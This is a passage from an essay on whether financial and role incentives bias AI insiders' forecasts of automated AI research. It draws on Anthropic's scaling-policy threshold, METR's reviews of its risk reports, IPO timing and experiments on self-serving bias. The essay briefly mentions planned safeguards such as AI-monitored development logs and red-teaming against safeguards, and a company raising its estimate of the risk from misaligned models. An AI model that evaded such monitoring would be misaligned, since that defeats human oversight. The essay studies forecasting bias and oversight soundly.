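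If insiders expect automation in 2031 and are four years too early, a listener may not need to know whether selection or motivated reasoning caused the error, because the right correction is four years either way. The cause matters more to someone trying to prevent the error. Selling their shares might help if owning them had changed insiders' beliefs, but it would do nothing about beliefs they already had when they joined.

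If selection is the cause, a better remedy is to survey more of the people who stayed out. AI Impacts points out that sorting people into groups doesn't bias an overall average unless some groups make more than their share of the predictions. In the bell-curve example, a journalist who interviews nine insiders and one outsider would hear an average of about 2032. If she weighted the two groups by their size, she would get the overall average of 2040.

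People can also discount insiders too much. In 2021 Lifland's median was 2060, and he generally assumed that people in AI and AI safety were biased towards short timelines or selected for holding them. By July 2022 he had concluded that he'd badly underestimated AI's progress on two standard tests, and he lowered his median by ten years.

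## The view that the incentives point both ways

On this view, nearly everyone who forecasts AI progress has some interest in the answer, so an argument from motive can also be used against people who expect slow progress. Shares give an AI researcher a reason to expect fast progress, but a professor who has told her students for ten years that current methods are about to stall has a reason to expect slow progress, because her reputation and perhaps her grants depend on it. A listener who discounts the researcher's forecast because of her shares but accepts the professor's has checked only one of them for bias. AI companies also have reasons to expect slow progress as well as fast, and no one can tell from motives alone which way their forecasts err.

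Readers pointed to financial incentives on both sides of a dispute about Mechanize, a start-up whose founders openly want to speed up AI development. The founders had written an essay attacking a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. One reader attributed the essay to motivated reasoning by people with enormous sums at stake. Another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that both would probably lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was tiny.

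A person's financial motive for holding an opinion is how much more they earn by holding it than by holding another, so salary alone is a poor measure. If Yudkowsky could make $550,000 in another job, he gains $50,000 a year from his warnings. His defenders said that he could easily match his pay elsewhere, whereas a founder of Mechanize could become a billionaire if the company succeeds. But the founders have alternatives too, since engineers who can make AI more capable can also find work making it safer.

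Both sides also appealed to timing. One of Mechanize's founders said he had expressed doubts about AI risk in hundreds of comments and messages from 2023 onwards, before he planned to start a company. Yudkowsky said he had already sharply changed MIRI's mission twice, and that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. These replies are more useful than the salary figures because outsiders can check whether someone published a view before he could profit from it. But they don't show whether the money later kept him from abandoning that view.

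MIRI and the AI companies may want opposite policies, but they have a similar financial interest in forecasting that powerful AI is near. Donors have little reason to fund urgent warnings about a technology that is 60 years away, and investors have little reason to fund its development. So when a safety organisation agrees with an AI company that powerful AI is near, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

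Evaluators have interests as well. METR, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, took no payment from the company but accepted free tokens (the units in which AI companies meter use of their models), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR has a reason to be gentle because it presumably wants Anthropic to give it access again. It also has a reason to find that AI research is accelerating, since its work matters more if that is true.

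### Why a company might prefer slow progress

One reason comes from Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds at which the company plans to have extra precautions in place. One threshold concerns AI-assisted research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect its AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

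Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the precautions that the company plans to complete by the time it meets the threshold, which require a lot of work. The company intends to run ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. It also intends its own testers to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programmes combined. Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to finishing this work, so anyone responsible for it would have had a reason to hope that the threshold was still some way off.

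A threshold also makes a small bias matter more. Suppose the threshold is an acceleration of 2, and a fair reading of the evidence gives 2.05 while a slightly hopeful one gives 1.95. Nobody would notice a 5% difference in a forecast of when AI will automate research, but here it determines whether the threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz warned that "you should expect rationalizations to occur as you rush to make releases". He expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if they cross it in a way that seems harmless. But he also expects them to act as if they had crossed one when the danger is obvious and the wording doesn't quite cover it.

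A company's employees don't all benefit from the same forecast. An engineer who has to build the logging system may want more time. A member of the safety team may get more staff and computing power once the company declares that it has met the threshold. A researcher with shares may care mainly about what investors will think. The phrase "the company's incentive" hides these differences, and the published forecast may depend on who drafts it.

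Reporting fast progress can also attract government scrutiny. After METR published its findings in November 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backed another writer's call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Congress would have had less reason to ask for the files of a company that had reported no acceleration.

Yet AI companies have asked for intervention themselves. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, describes a fortnight around the start of June in which both companies called for a global slowdown in advanced AI, released new flagship models and filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A cynic could see the warnings as advertising for how powerful the products were, while someone more sympathetic could see them as a commercial risk. Since the incentives can be read either way, they don't help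 much in deciding whether the companies believed the warnings.

The law on share sales provides another reason for caution. Anthropic registered its shares under the Securities Act of 1933 (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Under that law, buyers who lose money can sue the company if the registration statement contains a false statement or omission that would matter to an investor, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic promised self-improvement by 2028 and it didn't come, the share price could fall and buyers could sue, whereas they would have no loss to recover if the forecast were too modest and the price doubled.

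The same law discourages silence about danger. If fast self-improvement led a government to restrict Anthropic's models, buyers could lose money and ask why the company hadn't warned them. So a lawyer might want to tone down promises about self-improvement but spell out its risks.

Customers and investors also want to hear different things. A bank choosing an AI supplier may not want to hear that the supplier's products could soon escape human control, while a buyer of growth shares may be excited to hear how capable they will become. Mowshowitz found both messages in Anthropic's October prospectus. The company's business plan relied on self-improvement, but the company mentioned the danger to humanity only briefly and tried to sound like a normal business.

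### Altman on going public

In June 2026, after OpenAI had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to expect a listing within the next year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'*, citing a report by The Information, says he wrote that the faster self-improvement looked likely to come, the more it might be "advantageous to delay an IPO". The technology and the world might change in surprising ways, he wrote, and there could be good reasons to be a private company while that happened. But he added that OpenAI's need for money to pay for computing power could bring the listing forward.

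OpenAI made a milder version of the point in public. It said a listing "may be a while" because some of the things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expects to go public within the next year the Information reports*.

By September Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which he said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public", given what was happening with AI safety. Altman said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its business or shareholders. He also said the company had discussed pausing at new levels of capability to let safety work catch up. Shareholders in a listed company might well object to such a pause.

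If Altman meant what he told his staff, OpenAI's leaders have a reason to hope that self-improvement is slow, at least while they want to take the company public. Employees waiting for a listing to sell their shares freely have the same reason, although those shares might be worth much more if self-improvement is fast. This is evidence against the simplest version of the inflation view, that an AI company always gains from believing in an early date.

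OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to delay its IPO. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* points out that OpenAI risked a disappointing valuation because Anthropic's growth looked stronger and OpenAI was still burning cash. Ma describes a nervous stock market, in which SpaceX had raised $85 billion before its shares jumped and then quickly tumbled. A chief executive who has to postpone a listing for reasons like these would probably rather believe that his technology is advancing too fast for public markets. That would give him a motive to expect self-improvement early, so Altman's remark can support either accusation.

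His reasoning suggests a rough test. If OpenAI's leaders come to expect slower self-improvement, they should be more willing to go public, other things being equal. The test is only rough because slower progress might also make private investors less generous and leave OpenAI in more of a hurry to raise money from the public markets. Anthropic's leaders evidently didn't think that fast progress required them to stay private, since they listed in November, nine days after telling investors that their research had met the acceleration threshold.

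### The August 2026 risk report

Three months earlier, Anthropic had said in a public risk report that it had not met the threshold. Its risk reports assess the dangers from its models, including some it uses only internally. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that automated research carried a very low risk of catastrophe.

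The August report covered the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The company admitted some doubt about whether it was still below that threshold, and SiliconANGLE reported that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic expressed more doubt. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

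The public and private versions can both be accurate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the central estimate was 1.95 and its uncertainty followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. There would then be a 45% chance that the true figure was above 2. If the company thought its estimate ran high and lowered it to 1.8, the chance would still be 31%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could therefore be Anthropic's honest best guess and still have a substantial chance of being wrong. Readers of the public sentence could not work out how large that chance was.

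On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. On the same day, METR published a separate estimate that Anthropic's models were now improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in that assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

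Anthropic changed its position in the same period. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company first wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in a technical document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later, in a second amendment, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because the technical document concerns one model and the second amendment concerns where the company's research is heading.

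In the private version of the August report, Anthropic's staff wrote that they might be above 2. That counts against treating the report as motivated reasoning toward the conclusion that progress was slow, because the company was aware of the caveat and chose to leave it out of the public version. It may have wanted to avoid alarming people, to put off the duties that came with the threshold, or to keep the sentence short.

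Motivated reasoning could have entered earlier, when staff judged that their estimate was more likely too high than too low. They made that judgement on incomplete evidence, so a wish to stay below 2 could have influenced it. METR's later estimate suggests that the judgement may have been wrong. But METR measured progress up to October, with three more months of data, and a mistaken judgement wouldn't prove that anyone wanted a lower estimate.

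Anthropic also did several things that a company determined to look slow and safe would have avoided. In the August report, it disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz, who disagreed with much of the report, credited the company with revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. Anthropic showed METR the private version of the report, then let METR tell the public that the company might already have passed the threshold by July.

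The incentives had changed by 10 November. METR's review was public, so denying the acceleration would have been awkward. Leaving it out of a prospectus could have led to lawsuits, and some investors were probably pleased to hear about it. Anthropic also had more evidence than in August. Fear of lawsuits, a wish to please investors and an honest change of mind would each have led to the same announcement, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

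### When a motive is evidence

A listener who can't see the evidence has to decide how much to trust a speaker who has seen it. The speaker's motives matter because they change how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false.

Suppose a listener thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. She first asks an impartial expert, who says "fast" 80% of the time when progress will be fast and 20% of the time when it will be slow. In 100 cases of each kind, the expert says "fast" 100 times and is right in 80 of them. So when the listener hears "fast", she should put the chance of fast progress at 80%.

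Now the listener asks a researcher with shares, who says "fast" in 95 of 100 cases where progress is fast and in 60 of 100 where it is slow. On hearing "fast", the listener should raise her estimate of the chance of fast progress only to 95 out of 155, or 61%. But the researcher says "slow" in only 5 of the fast cases and 40 of the slow ones, so hearing "slow" should lower the estimate to 5 out of 45, or 11%. The impartial expert's "slow" would have lowered it only to 20%.

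The same calculation applies to a speaker with the opposite motive, such as a professor who has staked her reputation on slow progress. It also applies to a speaker with motives in both directions, when the listener has no idea which is stronger.

| Speaker | Chance of fast progress after hearing "fast" | Chance of fast progress after hearing "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 80% | 20% |
| Leans towards "fast" | 61% | 11% |
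| Leans towards "slow" | 89% | 39% |
| Equally likely to lean either way | 67.5% | 32.5% |

The last row matters most for AI companies. If the same person had equally strong reasons to exaggerate and to understate, the reasons would cancel out and leave the company as trustworthy as an impartial expert. But if one reason is stronger and the listener can't tell which, she learns less from the speaker's answer than she would from an impartial expert's, because he could have been biased towards whichever answer he gave.

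Because Anthropic's incentives point both ways, a critic who knows only that the company has incentives can't tell which of its statements to discount. If the duties attached to the threshold made the company lean towards "not yet", its August statement was weak evidence, and its November statement would have been strong evidence if METR hadn't already published its findings. If the coming share sale made the company lean towards "fast", the August statement deserved more weight and the November one less.

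Nobody has measured these percentages for people at AI companies. Estimating them would require a record of how often insiders said "fast" when progress turned out to be slow. Without that record, the 60% could as easily be 30%. Hearing "fast" from the researcher with shares would then raise the listener's estimate to 76%, nearly as high as hearing it from the impartial expert would.

The calculation also doesn't depend on whether the speaker is sincere. If a liar and a wishful thinker say "fast" equally often in the same circumstances, the listener should discount their forecasts equally. Sincerity does matter when the listener can ask follow-up questions, because a wishful thinker will usually give the real reasons for her forecast, which the listener can then examine.

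Even a heavily discounted speaker deserves some attention. In the example, if three researchers with shares all said "fast" and their errors were independent, the listener would move to about 80%, the same as after hearing it from one impartial expert. Colleagues who share data and talk every day don't make independent errors, so three people from the same company would count for less. But a listener who ignored them completely would stay at 50% and learn nothing from what they knew.

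Mowshowitz thinks outsiders made roughly this mistake before METR's November findings. Company insiders had been saying loudly that what they knew pointed to fast progress. Yet METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their surprise makes METR's result somewhat more convincing, because evaluators who expect little acceleration are unlikely to find it by wishful thinking. But it doesn't show that they had ignored insiders because those insiders held shares, since they could have had technical reasons for doubt.

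All of this applies when listeners rely on someone's word, but they can check an argument for themselves. Cotra argues, for example, that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because progress also depends on computing power. Her job at METR doesn't affect whether that follows. A critic has to show that a step is wrong or that she left out something important, and the same would be true if she held a billion dollars in shares.

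A motive can still affect which arguments people hear. A researcher might give five sound reasons to expect fast progress and never look for reasons to expect slow progress. The five reasons are still sound, but together they give a one-sided picture. The best response is to look for the missing reasons, perhaps by asking someone with the opposite motive, who has probably collected them already.

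Outsiders still have to take on trust the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that much of this evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it.

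## Whether money at stake changes what people expect

Economists and psychologists have randomly assigned students different financial stakes, usually a few pounds or dollars, and compared their forecasts. Nobody has done the same with AI researchers by giving shares to some of them at random. Because chance decides who gets which stake, the groups should start with much the same views, so selection can't easily explain a difference between their forecasts. The experimenter can also detect bias without knowing the right answer, because if people with the same information make systematically different forecasts depending on what they stand to gain, at least one group must be biased.

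### Forecasting the price of wheat

Mayraz tested his account of wishful thinking on 145 Oxford students, none of whom studied economics, finance or business. Each student looked at charts that supposedly showed the price of wheat, and predicted the price on day 100. About half were "farmers", who would sell wheat at that price, and the rest were "bakers", who would buy it. In most sessions a farmer earned £1 more for every £1,000 increase in the final price, and a baker earned £1 less. All the students could also earn a bonus for an accurate prediction.

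A farmer gained nothing by predicting a high price, because her prediction had no effect on it. A cautious farmer even had a reason to predict a low price, since the bonus would then make up for a poor sale. Farmers still predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, on average. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly £210 to £690, but chance would very rarely produce such a gap. The gap falls to £390 if the analysis includes 13 students who admitted afterwards that they had not always reported their best guess.

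The £452 gap between farmers and bakers is less than 4% of the possible range, since prices could fall between £4,000 and £16,000. If the two groups were equally biased in opposite directions, having a stake moved a student's prediction by about £226. Being a farmer or a baker accounted for only about 2% of the variation in predictions for the same chart.

Larger bonuses for accuracy did not narrow the gap, which was £298 when the maximum bonus was £1, £569 when it was £2 and £645 when it was £5. The increase may be due to chance, but Brunnermeier and Parker's model predicts a sharp fall. Even £5 is a small sum, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a mistake could ruin someone.

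The bias was larger where the evidence was less clear. On the six charts that students felt least sure about, the gap was £635, compared with £269 on the other six. But students who were generally more confident had a larger gap (£628) than less confident students (£276), although the evidence for that difference is weaker. An AI researcher who is confident in her forecast may therefore be just as biased as a less confident colleague looking at the same data.

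Mayraz asked the students whether they believed that market prices can be predicted, to check whether the bias came from students who thought the task was hopeless and wrote down the price they would have liked. If so, the gap should have been larger among students who thought prices were unpredictable, but it was £292 for them and £613 for those who thought prices were predictable. This comparison is also statistically weak, but it is some evidence against that explanation.

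### Taking a side

The gaps are larger in experiments where people represent someone and also have something to gain. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and three colleagues asked pairs of students to settle a lawsuit. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the set-up. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and both students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. They predicted what the judge had awarded, then had half an hour to agree on a payment. Each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to them, and a prediction within $5,000 of the judge's award earned another $1.

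Some students learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only after making their predictions. Pairs who knew from the start settled less often. The experimenters had expected this because they thought people would find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. An AI researcher is usually in the position of the students who learned their side first, since her company grants her shares before she sees most of its internal evidence.

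*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs across this series of experiments predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. The researchers ran the same case again with business students, whose results counted towards their grades. Among the 26 pairs who negotiated in the ordinary way, plaintiffs predicted on average $21,783 more than defendants. The judge had awarded $30,560. Nine of those pairs failed to settle, even though every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees.

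People can also become biased towards a side even when no money is at stake. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise that randomly assigned 391 law students to be the government's lawyer, the opposing lawyer or the judge in a mock Supreme Court case. Most students spent 40 minutes or less on the case. Afterwards, over half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the opposing lawyers. The judges' predictions fell in between. Spamann notes that such a gap doesn't show whether both sides were biased or only one.

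*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they are paid to. The 112 participants negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four. The buyer and the seller each had an agent, who advised on the price and then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent earned $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the panel's. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

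The agents seem to have believed these figures. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another 112 people, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were that close. Agents also said their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on their client for future work. The pay scheme made no significant difference to their private valuations, but each combination of side and pay scheme had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A financial stake in the price clearly wasn't necessary for the bias, though, because in the repeat experiment every agent earned a flat fee and sellers' agents still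 valued the company $5.2 million higher than buyers' agents did.

Professionals showed a smaller bias when Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors five difficult accounting problems. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference may understate the bias in real audits, because the job was imaginary and the auditors were on their guard. The consent form's title included the words "independence and bias", and the auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after being convicted of obstructing justice.

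A gap in pounds is hard to compare with a gap in millions of dollars, so the table also shows each gap divided by the standard deviation of the judgements within a group. These figures are approximate, and the one for the court case assumes that the two people in a pair made their predictions independently.

| Who made the judgement | What differed between the groups | Gap between averages | Gap in standard deviations |
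|---|---|---|---|
| Students predicting wheat prices | Whether they gained or lost from a high price | £452 | 0.3 |
| Business students predicting a court award | Plaintiff or defendant | $21,783 | 1.5 |
| Agents on several pay schemes, valuing a company | Working for seller or buyer | $7.8 million | 1.2 |
| Agents on a flat fee, valuing a company | Working for seller or buyer | $5.2 million | 1.0 |
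| Auditors judging accounts | Imagined working for company or investor | 8 percentage points | 0.4 |

The gap was smallest in the only experiment where people had money at stake but represented nobody. The tasks differ too much to prove that representing a side biases people more than money does, but the flat-fee result also suggests this. A researcher at an AI company owns shares and may also have to argue her employer's case. If these experiments are a guide, working for the company could bias her forecast more than owning shares in it does.

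Some evidence comes from people who negotiate or argue for a living. Teachers' unions and school boards often settle pay by comparing their district with similar ones, and Autor describes a survey that asked both sides which districts they considered comparable. The researchers concluded that the choices were self-serving, although negotiators may have named some districts as a tactic. People who forecast AI progress make a similar choice when they pick a past technology to compare it with. Spamann reviews research in which practising lawyers also made predictions that favoured their clients, but lawyers partly choose which side to work for.

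### Experiments that found little or no bias

Other experiments have looked for wishful thinking and found almost none. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu called the effect "elusive" in the title of a 1995 paper. They showed people two-colour grids or jars of beads and asked for the chance of drawing a particular colour. People gave similar answers whether that colour would win or lose them money. This fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as the evidence allows, because anyone looking at a jar can see roughly how many beads there are of each colour.

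Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the wheat results. They asked people for the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week, and paid them for accuracy. Some would also win a prize if the index moved that much, and others would win one if it didn't. Both groups thought a large move about equally likely. The evidence about share prices is ambiguous enough to allow wishful thinking, so a general tendency to believe in profitable outcomes should have made the two groups' estimates differ.

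Bar-Hillel and Budescu also argued that some earlier experiments had shown only that people like to bet on what they want to happen. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl drew a similar distinction in a 2007 review. They found that people's desires strongly affected their guesses about whether a marked card would come up, but found little evidence that people gave higher probabilities to outcomes they wanted. If a card has an even chance of coming up, someone who must answer yes or no can give the answer she hopes for without believing it is more likely. A journalist who asks an AI researcher to name a year may therefore hear more wishful thinking than one who asks for the probability of automation by 2028.

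In a 2021 paper, Kai Barron tested how people update their beliefs after good or bad financial news. Participants tried to work out which of two situations they were in, one of which would earn them more money. They gave no extra weight to good news, and on average their beliefs stayed close to what Bayes' rule requires. They also knew how reliable each piece of news was. Nobody knows how reliable an impressive AI demonstration is, since it could mean that research is nearly automated or that someone chose a good example. Barron's result suggests that a financial stake does little to distort beliefs when people know how reliable the evidence is. It is less informative about cases where they have to judge that for themselves.

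The bargaining result also looked weaker when Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Pairs who knew their sides before reading the case again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success because the effect had the same direction and they could explain it by how participants weighed the legal arguments. The replication casts more doubt on the size of the original effect than on its direction.

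People in a negotiation may also exaggerate on purpose. Kaplan and Ruffle, in *The Self‐serving Bias and Beliefs about Rationality*, argued that most earlier experiments had confused this tactic with sincere bias. In an experiment designed to remove the tactical motive, they found very limited support for the bias. However, they measured beliefs about other people's rationality, which are quite different from forecasts. Their criticism also applies less to the private valuations of the company, which the other negotiators never saw, and to the wheat predictions, which couldn't influence anyone.

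Pressure from colleagues can sometimes remove the bias. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, the bias disappeared when the people acting as auditors belonged to groups that pressured them to conform to the group's goals. This result challenged an earlier claim that auditors are psychologically unable to stay objective about clients. Similar pressure could reduce bias at an AI company whose staff admire careful forecasting, but pressure to share the company's optimism could increase it.

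### Forecasting one's own work

Unlike the students who predicted wheat prices, AI researchers are helping to bring about what they forecast. If an incentive makes people work faster, they may be right to predict that they will finish sooner, so the test for bias is whether their actual finishing times change as much as their predictions.

In 1997, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Heather MacDonald asked taxpayers when they would file their tax returns. People who expected a refund predicted earlier dates than people who didn't, but the refund had much less effect on when they filed. In a laboratory experiment, people who would earn money for finishing a word puzzle quickly predicted faster times, but their speed didn't improve to match. The incentive also led them to think more about their plans and less about how long similar tasks had taken them before. An AI researcher who wants to automate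 her own work by 2028 could make the same mistake by concentrating on the remaining steps and forgetting how often earlier projects overran.

Google provides the closest parallel to an AI company. In the 2000s it ran prediction markets where employees bet on questions such as whether a product would launch on time, using play money they could exchange for a chance at prizes. Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz reported in 2009 that the market prices were too optimistic about outcomes good for Google. The bias was stronger on days when Google's shares were rising.

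Mood is a simpler explanation for that pattern than share ownership, although the pattern is also what one might expect if owning shares affected forecasts. A 2% rise in one day barely changes how much an employee stands to gain from a successful product, but it may well put her in a good mood, and people in a good mood may be more hopeful about everything. Newly hired employees were also more likely to bet on the optimistic side. Inexperience or selection explains their optimism better than money does, because they had usually had less time than long-serving colleagues to build up gains on their shares.

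Cowgill and Zitzewitz published a larger study in 2015, covering markets at Google, Ford and a company they didn't name. Google's markets still stood out for their optimism. Yet the markets at all three companies forecast better than the companies' own experts, and experienced traders tended to bet against the biases. So employees' forecasts can be biased and still contain information that others lack. Unlike AI researchers forecasting several years ahead, though, the traders learned fairly soon whether they had been right.

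### Bankers who bought houses

Employees who bet play money on a launch date risk very little. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied mid-level managers who had far more to lose. These managers worked in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling home loans into investments and selling them. After American house prices crashed, many people suspected that the managers had seen the crash coming and kept quiet because they were earning so much. If so, they should have been careful about the houses they bought for themselves.

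Cheng and colleagues took the managers' names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced their home purchases through public records. They compared the managers with lawyers who didn't specialise in property and with share analysts who didn't cover housebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and probably received similar bonuses, which matters because a manager with a large bonus might buy a bigger house whatever she expects prices to do.

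The managers increased their investment in housing between 2004 and 2006, mainly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones, and they did not sell before the crash. They differed more from the comparison groups in Southern California, where the boom was greater, than around New York. In Los Angeles, prices fell by over 40% between the end of 2006 and the end of 2011. The managers' homes did significantly worse as investments than those of the comparison groups.

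This is good evidence that the managers were sincere, because they risked their own money in the market their employers were profiting from. Managers at firms whose shares did badly in the crisis also did especially badly with their own homes, so the firms' losses may have been partly due to what their staff sincerely believed.

It is weaker evidence that money caused the belief. These people weren't randomly assigned to securitisation, and those who trusted the housing market may have been more likely to choose the job. They may also have misjudged their careers. Between 2007 and 2009 they quickly sold the homes they had bought during the boom, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that they had expected their high pay to last. Some may have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against housebuilders' shares. And a fair-minded person with the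 same information might also have missed the bubble.

An early draft, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2012), also compared the securitisation managers with property lawyers, who knew the market well too but did better with their own homes. The lawyers' income probably depended less on the boom in mortgage investments, so the difference could be a sign of motivated reasoning. But the two groups also saw different parts of the market, and property lawyers may be more cautious.

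### From students and bankers to AI engineers

To convert these effects roughly into forecast errors, suppose, as in the earlier example about selection, that people's dates for the automation of AI research have a standard deviation of 5 years. A gap the size of the one between farmers and bakers would then be about 16 months. If both groups were equally biased in opposite directions, each would be about eight months from its unbiased date. With a gap the size of the one between buyers' and sellers' agents, each group would be off by two and a half to three years. An error of eight months would be small compared with other disagreements about AI, but an error of three years could affect when a government acts.

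The wheat price could change a student's earnings by at most £12, whereas an engineer with $5 million in shares has hundreds of thousands of times as much at stake. When Mayraz halved the stake in some sessions, the gap in price forecasts was £260 instead of £495, but this difference could have been chance. The engineer's bias can't be larger in the same proportion as her stake, or she would believe anything that raised the share price. A second million matters less to most people than the first, and she still has to reckon with evidence she can't deny. Her bias is probably larger than a student's, but nobody knows by how much.

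She also lives with her stake for years, often without being able to sell. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether a bias grows over time or wears off. In Spamann's study, one class learned its roles five days before the argument and showed less bias than the classes that had only about half an hour. But that class also read more about the case, so the extra time may not be the reason.

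Engineers know much more about AI than the students knew about wheat. That should help with questions their knowledge makes clearer, such as what current models can do. It helps less with predicting the results of research that nobody has done yet, and the securitisation managers were specialists too. Engineers also don't usually earn bonuses for accurate forecasts, although the experiments suggest that small bonuses wouldn't help much.

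An engineer at an AI company also chose her stake, whereas the students were assigned theirs. Mayraz cites a 1968 study by Knox and Inkster in which people at a racetrack became more confident in a horse after betting on it. The bettors had money on the horse, but they also wanted to have chosen well. Someone who turned down other jobs to join an AI company has both reasons to believe in it, and an experiment that assigns stakes at random leaves out the desire to have chosen well.

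When Anthropic's lockup ends, by mid-May 2027 for most holders, employees' decisions to keep or sell their shares will provide some evidence about engineers themselves. Those who keep most of their shares presumably believe in the company, but those who sell may just want to spread their risk. Now that the shares trade publicly, the company could also repeat Google's comparison by asking staff for forecasts every week. Share prices sometimes rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a change in interest rates. If employees then predicted earlier dates for automated research, the most likely causes would be their stake or their mood.

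## How raising money can persuade the person who raises it

Students who represented one side in a lawsuit or a company sale came to believe figures that suited their side. Someone who raises money for an AI company also has a side to argue, and may argue it to dozens of investors over several months. Having to convince others could lead her to believe her own pitch, an effect called self-persuasion.

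Suppose a founder thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research will be automated by 2028. Investors will ask why they should expect it, so she collects the best evidence she can find, practises explaining it and works out answers to the usual objections. After 40 meetings, she can give eight good reasons to expect automation but only three to doubt it. She has more reasons to expect it partly because she needed them for her pitch, so she can't infer much from the difference. If she forgets to allow for that, her estimate will rise above 30%, even if every slide she showed was accurate.

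### Self-deception as a way to deceive others

*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (Von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) proposes that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar may give herself away by seeming nervous, and she has to keep both the truth and the false story in mind. Someone who believes the story avoids both problems, and people may punish her less if it turns out to be false. A founder who privately expects automation in 2035 but tells investors 2028 has to remember which date each of her plans depends on. If she really expects it in 2028, she can answer their questions freely, and if she is wrong, she can truthfully say that she meant it.

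Self-deception is puzzling because the same person is both the deceiver and the deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers suggested that some mental processes are cut off from others, so a person could consciously remember something more convenient while an accurate memory remains outside her awareness.

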